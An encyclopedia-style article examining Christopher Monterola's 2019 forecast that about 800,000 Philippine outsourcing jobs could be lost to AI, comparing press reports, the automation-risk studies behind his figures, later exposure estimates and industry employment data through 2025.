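# Christopher Monterola on AI, Philippine jobs and the outsourcing industry

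## Monterola's public statements on AI and jobs, 2019 to 2026

Christopher Monterola is a physicist and data scientist at the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a graduate business school in Manila. In June 2019 he warned that around 800,000 Philippine outsourcing workers could lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) within about five years unless they learned new skills. Newspapers and a television network reported the number, sometimes leaving out the condition about new skills. The Philippine government later engaged him to help draft its AI strategy. In 2026 he was still speaking about AI and work, but by then he mostly discussed worldwide totals and sounded more hopeful.

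His background is in complex systems, the branch of physics that studies large numbers of interacting parts. His AIM staff profile, *Acd. Christopher P. Monterola*, lists a postdoctoral fellowship at a Max Planck institute in Dresden, teaching at the University of the Philippines, and time as founding head of the complex systems group at Singapore's Institute of High Performance Computing. He has published more than 100 peer-reviewed articles, in fields from statistical physics to neural networks and machine learning. In 2020 the National Academy of Science and Technology, the country's highest scientific advisory body, made him an academician. He heads AIM's Aboitiz School of Innovation, Technology, and Entrepreneurship, a post he still held in March 2026, when BusinessWorld interviewed him for *AIM targets expanding transnational programs in 2027* (2026). Labour economics is not among his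 listed fields, and most of the percentages he gave in 2019 came from surveys and studies he cited.

He was talking about business process outsourcing (BPO), in which a company pays an outside firm, often abroad, to do work such as customer calls, accounting or data entry. The Philippine industry counts BPO together with software and other technical services as IT-BPM (information technology and business process management). IT-BPM employed about 1.2 million people in 2019. By 2024 it employed 1.8 million and had revenue of US$38 billion, or 8.2% of GDP, according to the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. It is the country's second-largest source of foreign exchange, after money sent home by Filipinos abroad, and the world's second-largest outsourcing industry, after India's. Contact centres, which answer customers by phone,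 chat or email, accounted for 83% of the industry's revenue and 89% of its employment in 2024. AMRO regards this concentration as a weakness because machines can now do much routine customer support faster and more consistently than people.

### The warning of June 2019

Monterola spoke at the local chamber of commerce's Entrepreneurs' Summit in Cebu City on June 13, 2019. Outsourcing had driven Cebu's growth for a decade and employed around 160,000 people there at the end of 2018.

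Three Cebu outlets covered the talk. The fullest account, SunStar's *AI could affect 800K jobs in BPM by 2024*, contains the only English sentence in which Monterola himself quantifies the threat. His "conservative projection" for outsourcing workers over the next three to five years was that "about 80 percent of them without up-skilling will potentially be compromised". Lorenciana reported in The Freeman's *BPO workers warned* that around 800,000 might lose their jobs in the next five years if they did not upgrade their skills. Cebu Daily News' *Around 800K BPO employees may lose jobs by 2024 due to automation* gives the same number and puts the condition first, in a sentence beginning with "Unless".

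The national broadcaster GMA carried the warning in two online items based on television reports. According to GMA News' *AI to render 800,000 call center workers jobless in 5 years*, AI would put some 800,000 people out of work. Rita's *800k BPO workers may lose jobs as artificial intelligence use emerges* quotes Monterola in Filipino. Neither item gives a calendar date. One refers to a "Saturday" broadcast and the other to a "Monday" broadcast, so it is uncertain how soon they followed the Cebu summit. The Filipino quotation appears in none of the Cebu accounts, which suggests that a GMA reporter interviewed him separately.

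| Report | Jobs | Period | What happens to them | Condition about skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunStar | about 800,000 of 1.2 million; "about 80 percent" in his words | 3 to 5 years; 2024 | "affected" (reporter); "potentially be compromised" (Monterola) | Yes: "without up-skilling" |
| Lorenciana | around 800,000 | 5 years | workers "might lose" them | Yes: "if they don't upgrade" |
| Cebu Daily News | around 800,000 | 3 to 5 years | workers "could lose" them | Yes: "Unless" |
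| GMA News | some 800,000 | 5 years | workers "rendered jobless" | None |
| Rita | around 800,000; "Eighty percent" in his words | 5 years | workers "projected to lose" them | None |

All of these reports include the figure 800,000, but always in the reporter's wording. In direct quotations, once in English and once in Filipino, Monterola says 80 percent.

His English sentence has three hedges: "potentially", "without up-skilling", and the vague verb "compromised", which could cover a job that changes a great deal as well as one that disappears. But "conservative" implies that he thought the real share might be higher. It is also unclear whether he meant that 80 percent of all outsourcing workers would be at risk if nobody retrained, or 80 percent of only those who failed to retrain. Under the second reading, the total depends on how many retrained. If 500,000 out of a million workers had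 learned new skills, 400,000 jobs would be at risk rather than 800,000.

On either reading, the condition changes what evidence would count against him. A headcount is enough to test the flat claim that 800,000 people will be out of work by 2024, but testing the conditional claim also requires knowing how many workers retrained and whether those who did not were the ones who lost their jobs.

In the first GMA item, Monterola suggests that workers who lose their jobs learn other skills to get new ones, whereas the Cebu reports present training as a way workers might keep their present jobs. The item also refers to "call center workers", while the Cebu papers wrote of BPO workers in general. Panay News' *AI to render 800,000 call center workers jobless in 5 years* repeated the GMA item almost word for word under the same headline, so readers of that regional paper saw the starkest version of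 the warning.

The Filipino quotation is milder than the text around it. Monterola said "Eighty percent ang ini-imagine na puwedeng in the next five years mawala", and then specified "mga BPO natin". In English, this means that people imagine eighty percent could disappear from our BPOs in the next five years. *Puwede* means "can" or "may", and *ini-imagine* has no subject, so he does not say who imagines this. Rita's opening sentence turns the remark into a projection that the workers will lose their jobs. The quotation has no condition about skills, but a broadcast clip of about a dozen words is weak evidence that he had dropped that condition. The same item also reports a much lower estimate from the Department of Labor and Employment, of fewer than 100,000 low-skilled workers affected.

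The figures of 80 percent and 800,000 do not fit the workforce of 1.2 million that SunStar gives. Eighty percent of 1.2 million is 960,000, and the difference of 160,000 jobs is as large as Cebu's whole outsourcing industry was at the time. Most likely, Monterola or someone listening to him took 80 percent of a round million, since both Lorenciana and Cebu Daily News report him saying that the industry employed "more than one million" people. None of the reports gives the calculation.

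Monterola cited chatbots as the cause. According to SunStar, he argued that a chatbot can deal with customers without human supervision because it has pre-programmed responses to basic inquiries. Such a program matches what the customer types or says to a list of expected questions and returns the stored answer, but a question that is not on the list has to go to a person. The first GMA item reports that he added that machines could handle calls more easily and efficiently than people. Rita also writes in the article that machines would cost outsourcing firms less than staff, but does not attribute this point to Monterola.

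It is hard to see how that mechanism could cause a loss of 80 percent. If contact centres had the same share of outsourcing jobs in 2019 as in 2024, 89 percent, they employed about 1.07 million of the 1.2 million workers. Losing 800,000 jobs from contact centres alone would mean losing three-quarters of the jobs there, and losing 960,000 would mean nine in ten. For scripted answers to do that within five years, agents would have to be spending the great majority of their working time on questions simple enough to script, and nearly all the client companies would have to switch to chatbots. The 2019 reports contain no estimate of either. They also don't mention programs that compose their own answers, which are much more capable than the chatbots he described and reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022, more than halfway through the forecast period.

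According to the first GMA item, Monterola also said that the number of people working in BPO was already declining, against earlier projections of 20 percent growth a year. Lorenciana, drawing on an earlier interview with Wilfredo Sa-a Jr., the managing director of Cebu's industry association, wrote instead that automation had slowed employment growth. The GMA reporter may have turned a shortfall against the projection into a decline, an easy mistake to make when condensing an interview.

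In the same talk, Monterola said that about 49 percent of the country's labour force needed new skills, and that 78 percent of its workers held jobs with a 50 percent chance of automation. Farm and construction workers were among the most exposed. These figures come from surveys and studies of automation risk, which estimate how much of an occupation's work machines could technically do. Unlike the 80 percent figure for outsourcing, they do not include a date by which this would happen.

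Monterola told his Cebu audience that new technology "will also produce new opportunities and we want to be ready for this", and he named programming, technology design and systems analysis among the jobs of the future. Even the first GMA item, the bleakest of the five, ends with his view that more types of jobs would appear. He gave no number for these new jobs, in Cebu or on television, so the only number headlines could use was the one for job losses.

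### The years between, 2019 to 2025

On November 7, 2019, five months after the summit, the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) signed an agreement with Monterola and his AIM colleague Erika Legara to draft a national plan for AI, according to BusinessWorld's *DTI engages data scientists for AI industry road map*. The department was interested in growth. BusinessMirror's *PHL artificial intelligence road map in the works, DTI chief Lopez says* (2019) presented the project as a sign that the Philippines could become an AI "powerhouse" in Southeast Asia.

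DTI published the plan, the *National AI Strategy Roadmap*, in May 2021. It names no authors, so its statements should be attributed to the department rather than to Monterola, but it is the nearest thing to a statement on jobs from a project of his in these years. The roadmap says machines will take over many "low-level and routine-driven" jobs, and that this change, which had begun in high-wage countries, would soon reach the Philippines. The largest block of automatable work it identifies is in agriculture, the equivalent of 6 million jobs. The department presents outsourcing mainly as something to build on, and hopes the country will move from a "BPO services hub" to a hub for big data processing and analytics. Neither the 800,000 figure nor the 80 percent figure appears. The roadmap directly mentions the loss of BPO jobs only once, in a passage on regulation, which says lawmakers had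 talked more about AI's disruptive effects, such as job losses in that sector, than about a legal framework for the technology.

The document doesn't show whether Monterola had changed his mind or the department preferred a different emphasis. Two of its 42 tasks do address displacement. Agencies are to identify jobs that are vulnerable to automation, and to track how many jobs joint projects between universities and companies displace, create or transform.

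At the launch on May 5, 2021, he and Legara spoke about what AI could do for agriculture, manufacturing, government and healthcare, as DTI (2021) recorded in its staff newsletter. In a BusinessWorld report on the event, Ibañez (2021) cited him on the plan for a national AI research centre.

On June 1, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Monterola's school, AIM, held a public discussion of the program. More than 750 people attended, in person or online. AIM described Monterola as "bullish on AI". He had ChatGPT write video scripts and physics tests and answer in Filipino, spoke of trade-offs over privacy and biased training data, and told the audience that people needed to be well versed in the technology to be ready for the future. The subject was education, and the question about jobs concerned teachers rather than call-centre workers. Legara answered that AI would not necessarily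 eliminate jobs but would eliminate tasks within them. This was her view, not the whole panel's, and it is hard to square with a forecast that 80 percent of an industry's workers could be in danger.

No known statement by Monterola himself on job losses dates from 2020 to 2025. The five-year period in his forecast for the outsourcing industry ended in June 2024, and no known report shows him defending, revising or withdrawing the forecast.

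### The statements of 2026

He returned to the subject in a 2026 keynote at the University of Santo Tomas in Manila, reported by the university's student newspaper, The Varsitarian (2026). This time he cited global projections, originally from the World Economic Forum, that AI could displace 85 million jobs by 2030 and create 97 million. He said "the good thing" is that people who get one of the 97 million will tend to be well paid, because these are emerging jobs.

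Together, the projections imply a net gain of 12 million jobs worldwide, but they do not show where the gain would fall or who would benefit. A contact-centre agent in Cebu who loses her job to a machine is not helped by a new data science job abroad, or by one at home that she cannot fill. Monterola's wording allows for this, since he promised the good pay only "if you become part of" the 97 million. His 2019 condition about skills remains in that "if", but it now applies to who shares in the gains rather than who keeps a job.

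He gave much the same account in his March 2026 interview with BusinessWorld. About "80 million or something" jobs would go, he said, but "the other interesting story" was that the technology would create more than that. He called this outcome a hope. AIM's plan to expand its undergraduate degrees with foreign partner universities prompted the interview, and a school that teaches data science benefits when people believe that new skills lead to the new jobs. That interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the belief, though not a reason to think it false.

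Monterola also warned in the keynote that job displacement had already begun. He mentioned recent layoffs at technology companies and reports that one bank had raised its projected job cuts from 4,000 to 12,000. The Varsitarian does not name the bank. The first figure matches DBS, a Singapore bank that expected AI to reduce its need for temporary and contract staff by about 4,000 over three years, as Fortune (2025) reported. The second figure does not fit DBS, which had only 8,000 to 9,000 such workers and said that permanent staff would be unaffected. Cutting 12,000 jobs would have required cutting permanent staff too, and there is no known report that DBS abandoned its assurance to them. Monterola may have had another bank in mind or combined announcements from more than one.

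If it was DBS, the example is weaker evidence of layoffs than it sounds, because the bank planned to let temporary contracts lapse as projects ended and expected to add 1,000 AI positions. But its chief executive, Piyush Gupta, was more pessimistic than Monterola about what would follow. He said that for the first time in 15 years in the post, he was "struggling to create jobs".

Monterola also showed a video of AI hotel assistants talking to one another to illustrate what he saw as a central problem, that the technology already exists but its benefits are unevenly spread. He told the audience that he had made a digital twin of himself that students could consult "24/7", and that this had changed how people came to him for guidance. The twin is a small example of AI doing part of a professor's work without replacing him. He called himself a "techno-optimist".

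Monterola had also been optimistic in Cebu, where he spoke of new opportunities. His figures changed more. In 2019 he gave a share of one industry in the Philippines, with a date, but no figure for new jobs. In 2026 he gave figures for both losses and gains, but they were global and came from other people's projections. He doesn't mention call centres in either 2026 report, or give a new estimate for the industry whose workers he had warned in 2019.

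## The automation studies behind his figures

Monterola co-wrote the study that most likely supplied the percentages he gave in Cebu. His author page in the research database of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a government think tank, is titled *Christopher Monterola, Ph.D* and lists a single publication, a 2019 working paper from AIM's policy centre. *Mapping Philippine Workers at Risk of Automation in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, whose lead author was Jamil Paolo Francisco, took its scores from an earlier study of American jobs, and Monterola's own examples point to the same study.

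### Where the percentages came from

According to SunStar, Monterola said the jobs most likely to be automated were telemarketers, title examiners (who check property records) and hand sewers. He said the least likely were recreational therapists, supervisors of mechanics, and emergency management directors. These jobs appear in the same order at the two ends of a ranking of 702 American occupations in *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013).

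The sector figures also match the ranking. Cebu Daily News gave 87 percent for agriculture workers and 88 percent for construction workers. In the ranking, "miscellaneous agricultural workers" score 0.87 and construction labourers 0.88. The newspaper next listed "door to door sales workers, news and street vendors" without a number, and the ranking has an entry with almost exactly that name at 0.94.

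But these scores are for single occupations, not sectors as the newspaper called them. Scores vary widely within farming, where "farmers, ranchers, and other agricultural managers" score only 0.047 on the same list. A Filipino who farms her own small plot could fall under either entry. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated the automation potential of whole sectors at 48 percent for agriculture and 41 percent for construction, according to BusinessWorld's *Automation likely to impact 18 million PHL jobs*.

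The other two percentages are harder to trace. The economist Emmanuel Esguerra summarised the AIM working paper in his 2019 review of research on Philippine jobs, *Automation, gigs, and other labor market tales*, reporting an average automation probability of 68 percent, with 65 percent of workers in high-risk jobs. His summary does not include Monterola's claim that 78 percent of workers have a 50 percent chance of automation, but the claim is compatible with it if "a 50 percent chance" means "at least 50 percent". Studies of this kind usually call a job high-risk at a probability of 70 percent or more. If 65 percent of workers meet that threshold, 78 percent could well meet a threshold of 50 percent.

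Lorenciana attributed the claim that 49 percent of the labour force needed new skills to "a study", while the other two Cebu reports attributed it to a survey. The same number appears in a 2016 study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, as the share of Philippine jobs at high risk of automation. Someone may have turned "at high risk" into "must be reskilled", but the sources of both the 49 and the 78 percent figures remain unconfirmed.

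### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates what each occupation requires of workers. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Cashiers and data entry keyers got a 1, while nurses and clergy got a 0.

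A statistical model then extended these labels to the full list. It used nine O*NET ratings of abilities and conditions that the researchers considered obstacles for machines:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces;
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

From the 70 labelled cases, the model (a Gaussian process classifier) learned which combinations of ratings tended to go with a 1. It gave every occupation a value *f* for how automatable it looked, with similar occupations getting similar values, and converted that value into a probability:

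P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A value of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and higher values bring it closer to 1. None of the six occupations Monterola named was among the 70, so all six scores are the model's extrapolations.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, using 100 random splits. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. Frey and Osborne accepted that some labels could be wrong, so they used the model's figures even where these contradicted the labels. For instance, they had labelled waiters 0, but the model gave waiters 0.94.

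They classed any occupation scoring 0.7 or above as high-risk, which put 47 percent of US employment in that group. Esguerra explains that both the AIM paper and the ILO's 2016 study mostly applied the American scores to the matching job titles in the Philippine labour force survey, instead of repeating the labelling. Their totals still differed, at 65 percent of workers and 49 percent of jobs, so how each study matched titles and selected data probably matters a good deal.

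### Why a risk score is not a forecast

About 41.3 million Filipinos were employed in October 2018, and 78 percent of them is 32 million people. The scores do not support multiplying that number by a 50 percent chance of automation to conclude that 16 million jobs will go.

The probability applies to the occupation as a whole, not to individual workers. If an occupation with two million workers scores 0.5, the model gives even odds that machines could do that job, which does not imply that one million of those workers will be replaced.

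The scores also don't indicate when jobs would be automated. Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs might be automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They suggested reading the scale as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring jobs automated first, but that gives only an order, so the 16 million figure would be the same whether the change took five years or fifty.

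The scores do not predict whether employers will buy the machines. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", Frey and Osborne wrote, and they listed factors they had left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. Wages matter especially in the Philippines, where low pay in routine service jobs may make it uneconomical to replace people with machines, as Esguerra notes. The scores also leave out any new jobs that automation creates.

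Which workers count as at risk depends on the cutoff a researcher uses. Dagooc's *Jobs in services industry at risk due to automation* (January 2019) reported on an AIM study that counted only the 50 most at-risk occupations. Those occupations accounted for 16 percent of Philippine jobs, and the study found that graduates were more at risk than people with less schooling. Two months later, Francisco told a forum at AIM that the most vulnerable were the young, farm workers, the less educated and the poor, according to *Transformation of Work* (2019), an account by APRU, an association of Pacific Rim universities.

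Both findings can follow from the same scores. The top 50 entries in Frey and Osborne's ranking all score 0.97 or higher, and many are office jobs such as bank tellers, bookkeepers and loan officers. Farm labourers score 0.87, well below the top 50 but well above a cut-off of 0.7. If AIM also used this ranking in January, changing the cut-off was enough to shift the group at risk from graduates to farm labourers.

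The most serious objection to the method is that it treats an occupation as either wholly automatable or not at all. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), whose work Esguerra reviews, looked instead at the tasks individual workers reported doing. They found that an average of 9 percent of jobs in 21 richer countries were at high risk. Retail sales shows why the results differ so much. Frey and Osborne gave salespeople a 92 percent probability of automation, but 96 percent of salespeople work in groups or deal with customers face to face, which is hard to automate. Esguerra found no comparable estimate for developing economies.

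A University of the Philippines thesis, *Automation risk and job polarization in the Philippines* (2025), later tested whether similar scores predict what happens to jobs. It built an automatability index for 443 Philippine occupations from their tasks and compared it with employment data from 2018 to 2023. Middle-wage occupations shrank while low- and high-wage ones grew, but the index had only limited and inconsistent effects on job growth.

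### Eighty percent in five years

Frey and Osborne did not score outsourcing as an industry, and their scores for the jobs within it vary widely. Telemarketers and data entry keyers score 0.99, bookkeeping clerks 0.98 and computer support specialists 0.65. Customer service representatives, the closest American title to most contact-centre agents, score 0.55, which is not high-risk by the usual definition.

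That score, 0.55, now looks too low. It depends partly on the assumption that work requiring social skills would be hard to automate, and in 2013 Frey and Osborne could still point out that chat programs failed to pass for human even in typed conversation. ChatGPT appeared nine years later. But 0.55 was the score available to anyone using their figures in 2019.

The published figure closest to Monterola's 80 percent comes from the ILO's 2016 research on five Southeast Asian countries. *ASEAN in Transformation* lists outsourcing as one of the five industries the ILO examined in detail, and this work is usually quoted as putting 89 percent of Philippine outsourcing workers at high risk. To reach 89 percent, the ILO must have matched most contact-centre agents to job titles with much higher scores than customer service representatives. Monterola may have called 80 percent "conservative" because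 he had the 89 percent figure in mind, though no report says so.

The ILO used a much longer time frame than Monterola's three to five years. It warned of high risk over "the next couple of decades" and said mass displacement was not imminent, according to UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016).

In September 2018, nine months before the Cebu summit, the technology company Cisco and the consultancy Oxford Economics published an actual forecast that 4.5 million Filipino workers, just over 10 percent of the workforce, would be displaced by 2028, as Inquirer's *Automation, AI seen killing more PH jobs* reported. The largest projected losses were in agriculture, at 1.2 million. Construction was expected to add 460,000 jobs, even though Frey and Osborne rate its labourers as highly automatable, with a score of 0.88.

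The trade department (DTI) has also used a lower share for outsourcing. Its undated press release, *PH to develop AI-enabled workforce to address the threat of AI*, cites an estimate that AI would "affect" half of the industry's 1.3 million jobs. No known study supports the loss of 80 percent of outsourcing jobs within five years. The ILO's work contains a precedent for the high share but not for the five-year deadline.

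### The newer estimates

Later researchers measured AI exposure, the degree to which AI can do or assist with an occupation's tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, a paper by Cucio and Hennig (2025) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that about a third of Filipino workers were highly exposed. The paper then divided these workers into those AI would probably help and those it might replace.

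Cucio and Hennig combined labour force survey data with a second score, for complementarity, which is high where AI is likely to assist the worker. AI can do much of the reading and writing in a judge's job, but courts will probably want a person to answer for the verdict, a protection that data entry clerks lack. About 60 percent of the highly exposed workers also had high complementarity. According to Cebu Daily News' *IMF: 36% of PH jobs at high risk from AI disruption, automation*, an IMF report of December 2024 put the share of Philippine jobs that were highly exposed at 36 percent and the share at risk of replacement at 14 percent. Cucio and Hennig found that outsourcing had a larger proportion of jobs at risk than any other sector.

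The World Bank's figure was nearly twice as high. According to Manila Bulletin's *Women's jobs more at risk to AI in Philippines* (2025), the Bank classed 26 percent of Philippine jobs as highly exposed with low complementarity. The Bank was describing displacement by digital technologies in general, which may explain some of the difference.

In a 2026 brief on generative AI, which produces text and images, the ILO counted 12.7 million exposed jobs in the Philippines, more than one in four, according to the trade-development site eTrade for all. A related ILO brief on Southeast Asia gives the share as 28.1 percent. Only 3.6 percent of jobs were in the highest exposure category, where displacement is a serious risk, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026). For most of the other exposed jobs, the ILO expected AI to take over some tasks and change the job.

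The risk was far higher in clerical jobs. Of these, 93.7 percent were exposed and 37.8 percent were in the highest category, the Visayan Daily Star reported. Esguerra links the growth of clerical employment in the Philippines partly to contact centres and back offices, so the 37.8 percent is a better guide to outsourcing than the national 3.6 percent, though it is not an estimate for the industry.

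| Estimate | What it counts | Share of Philippine jobs or workers |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2016, in Esguerra | Jobs with at least a 70% probability of automation | 49% |
| AIM working paper, 2019, in Esguerra | Workers in jobs with a high probability of automation | 65% |
| IMF, December 2024, in Cebu Daily News | Workers at risk of replacement by AI | 14% |
| World Bank, 2025, in Manila Bulletin | Jobs highly exposed to digital technologies, with low complementarity | 26% |
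| ILO, 2026, in BusinessWorld | Jobs in the highest category of exposure to generative AI | 3.6% |

The numbers fell mainly because the newer studies measured something different. The older studies measured whether machines of any kind, including robots, could do a whole job. That included the jobs of farm labourers and building workers, who are numerous in the Philippines. Studies of AI exposure focus mostly on work with information, so they leave out much manual labour. According to Manila Bulletin's *Filipino jobs may get some reprieve from AI* (2025), World Bank researchers attribute developing countries' lower exposure partly to this different mix of jobs. The IMF method also excludes exposed workers whom AI is likely to help, and the ILO's 3.6 percent covers only the most exposed group.

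The fall is therefore not evidence that AI turned out weaker than expected or that call centres became safer. The studies also differ on who is at risk. In the AIM paper, workers without a high school education had the higher average risk, whereas Cucio and Hennig found that the most exposed were young, urban, college-educated, well-paid service workers, and that women were more exposed than men. The second group is much more like outsourcing staff, so Monterola's choice of industry has held up better than his percentages for the whole country.

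### The World Economic Forum's totals

The global figures Monterola used in 2026, 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created, come from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2020*, which drew on a survey of employers. The Forum gave them for 2025, so the forecast period had ended before he spoke. The Varsitarian, a student newspaper, gave the year as 2030 in its report of his keynote. It is unclear whether he or the newspaper changed the date.

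The Forum's 2025 edition projects that 92 million jobs will be displaced and 170 million created by 2030, a net gain of 78 million, compared with 12 million in the older pair of figures. The newer figures would have suited his hopeful argument better. However, they also include jobs gained and lost through population change, the shift to clean energy and other causes, so they do not measure the effect of AI alone. *WEF 2025 affirms PH private sector's proactive approach* (Batapa-Sigue, 2025), a commentary on what the report means for the Philippines, names clerical roles as the ones that automation threatens.

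## Outsourcing employment since the 2019 forecast

The five-year period in Monterola's forecast ended in June 2024. At the end of that year, Philippine outsourcing employed about 1.82 million people, roughly 590,000 more than at the end of 2018. The industry added another 70,000 to 80,000 jobs in 2025.

### The headcount, year by year

The yearly totals come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), the industry's main trade body. In the table, "about" marks a figure calculated from other published numbers.

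| Year-end | IT-BPM workers | Revenue, US$ | Contact-centre segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1.23 million | – | – |
| 2019 | 1.3 million | 26.3 billion | – |
| 2020 | 1.32 million | 26.7 billion | – |
| 2021 | about 1.4 million | 29.5 billion | – |
| 2022 | about 1.56 million | about 32.5 billion | – |
| 2023 | about 1.69 million | about 35.5 billion | – |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 38 billion | 1.62 million |
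| 2025 | 1.9 million | 40 billion | 1.68 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.96 million | 42.3 billion | 1.73 million |

The industry gained 71,000 workers in 2019, according to *IT-BPM industry revenue, headcount up in 2019* (Cahiles-Magkilat, 2020), so it began that year with about 1.23 million. This matches the 1.2 million in the Cebu coverage of Monterola's talk. ABS-CBN News (2021) reported a further gain of 23,000 in 2020, despite the pandemic. *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (The Philippine Star, 2022) said the industry wanted to add 1.1 million jobs to reach 2.5 million, which implies it had about 1.4 million in 2021.

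The 2022 and 2023 figures are calculated backwards from the 2024 total, which comes from Malaya (2024). IBPAP said the industry added 135,000 jobs in 2024, according to the trade site Nearshore Americas. Employment grew 8.2 percent in 2023, according to Ammachchi (2026) in *The Philippine Paradox*. The 2025 total and the 2026 forecast come from Cruz (2026) in *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets*.

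The contact-centre column comes from that segment's own association, as reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The association also counts back-office work such as accounting and human resources, so fewer than 1.68 million people were answering customers in 2025. The segment probably did worse than the whole industry in 2020. *Industry Briefer IT-BPM Industry* (2021) reports that contact centres were "down" that year, while healthcare services and companies' in-house centres gained.

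IBPAP lobbies for the industry, and its figures differ from the government's. The Philippine Statistics Authority found that IT-BPM revenue fell 12.9 percent in 2020, to 739 billion pesos, then grew 14.8 percent in 2021. IBPAP reported a rise of 1.4 percent for 2020. At that year's exchange rate, 739 billion pesos was about US$15 billion, little more than half of IBPAP's total, so the two were evidently not counting the same businesses. Nearshore Americas reports only 849,000 outsourcing workers, less than half of IBPAP's count. Even so, IBPAP would have had to make an extraordinary error to report half a million extra jobs if the industry had lost 800,000.

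### Was the workforce already shrinking in 2019?

Outsourcing employment grew 2 percent in 2017 and 5.1 percent in 2018, according to BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* (2019), and 5.8 percent in 2019. These figures contradict the remark that GMA News attributed to Monterola.

Growth had slowed, though, from 10.6 percent in 2013, and in late 2019 IBPAP cut its projection for employment growth from 8 percent a year to between 3 and 7 percent. Hanumantha Karthik of Everest Group, a consultant who worked on the new projection, said revenue was growing faster than headcount worldwide because of the shift towards automation. If Monterola said something similar, he was right about the trend, but the remark as broadcast was wrong.

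Monterola also mentioned projected growth of 20 percent a year, which does not match IBPAP's employment projection. The closest published number is 19.8 percent, the growth in 2016 of a category of national output that includes outsourcing. ABS-CBN News' *BPOs to feel artificial intelligence 'reality' in next 3 to 5 years* (2018) reports that figure and growth of 9.2 percent for the same category in 2017. Monterola may have had that slowdown in mind, but it was in output growth, and employment kept rising.

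### The rival forecasts

Other forecasters expected far smaller losses. In January 2018, IBPAP predicted that AI would replace 40,000 to 50,000 "low-skilled" or process-driven jobs within five years, according to ABS-CBN News. Rita reported that the Department of Labor and Employment (DOLE) expected fewer than 100,000 low-skilled workers to be affected, and the industry to create more than 600,000 new jobs for middle- and high-skilled workers.

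| Forecast | Jobs lost or affected | Jobs created | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBPAP, January 2018 | 40,000 to 50,000 | not given | 5 years |
| Monterola, June 2019 | about 800,000 without new skills | not given | 3 to 5 years |
| DOLE, 2019 | fewer than 100,000 | more than 600,000 | not given |

DOLE's forecast came closest on net employment. It implies a gain of more than 500,000 jobs even if every affected worker lost a job. The industry added about 490,000 jobs between mid-2019 and mid-2024, with each mid-year figure estimated as the midpoint between year-end totals. But DOLE set no deadline, so its forecast would have been right whenever the industry had added that many jobs. IBPAP's 2018 forecast covered only job losses, and it can't be checked because nobody has counted how many jobs AI replaced.

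IBPAP's late 2019 projection passed the strictest test. It forecast between 1.42 and 1.57 million workers in 2022, and the actual number was about 1.56 million, near the top of that range. In 2020 the industry had lowered the forecast to growth of 2.7 to 5 percent a year because of the pandemic, which proved too low.

DOLE was less clearly right about the reason. It expected the industry to turn to high-value work, but contact centres and related back-office services still employed 89 percent of the workforce in 2025. In 2018, ABS-CBN News put contact centres at four-fifths of the industry. The definitions may differ, and jobs within the segment may have become more demanding, but there was no visible move to other segments.

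Ernesto Pernia, then the government's socioeconomic planning secretary, was also pessimistic. He said in January 2018 that AI would hit outsourcing harder within three to five years and that machines would make voice services unnecessary. He also thought companies relying on the "old mode" of human interaction were unlikely to invest further in the Philippines.

### What a rising total can hide

An industry can grow while replacing some of its workers with machines. If AI had eliminated 800,000 positions between 2019 and 2024, the industry would have needed to create about 1.3 million others to reach its actual size. Revenue per worker makes losses on that scale hard to believe. It was about US$20,200 in 2019 and US$21,100 in 2025, an increase of 4 percent, well below inflation. If machines had taken over much of the work, revenue per worker should have risen noticeably, unless clients were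 also paying much less for the same service.

Smaller losses could easily go unnoticed. Contact centres lose around 40 percent of their staff each year, according to Malaya. In a workforce of 1.62 million, that is about 650,000 departures, many of them to other contact centres. A company that needs fewer agents can stop replacing those who leave.

Ayeng describes the contact-centre association's best-known figure for 2025, an increase of 60,000, as "new agents hired", but it is the net change after departures. Because turnover is high, the number of people hired must have been many times higher, and it could have fallen by tens of thousands from one year to the next while total employment kept rising.

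AI's effect on employment also depends on demand. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which customer support workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with AI assistance. A contact centre with the same number of customers would then need about 13 percent fewer working hours, equivalent to about 210,000 jobs across the Philippine contact centre segment in 2024. Employment grew, so either few companies achieved gains that large or clients sent enough extra work to absorb them. Punongbayan notes that cheaper service can attract new contracts, and that hiring might still have been stronger without automation.

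One rough check on that last possibility is to extend the 3 to 7 percent annual growth that IBPAP expected in late 2019, before generative AI. Starting from 1.3 million workers in 2019, that growth would produce 1.55 to 1.95 million by 2025. The actual figure of 1.9 million is near the top of that range, so even if AI prevented some jobs, the industry still grew within the range it had expected.

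The technology also changed during the forecast period, when ChatGPT overtook the scripted chatbots Monterola had described. Employment grew 8.2 percent in 2023, faster than in any year from 2017 to 2020, though Ammachchi, the source of the 2023 figure, writes that growth has slowed since ChatGPT took over. Growth was about 8 percent again in 2024, then fell to around 4 percent in 2025. The years to 2024 are a fair test of Monterola's deadline, but because companies take time to rebuild their operations around a new technology, they don't reliably show how language models will eventually affect employment.

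### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

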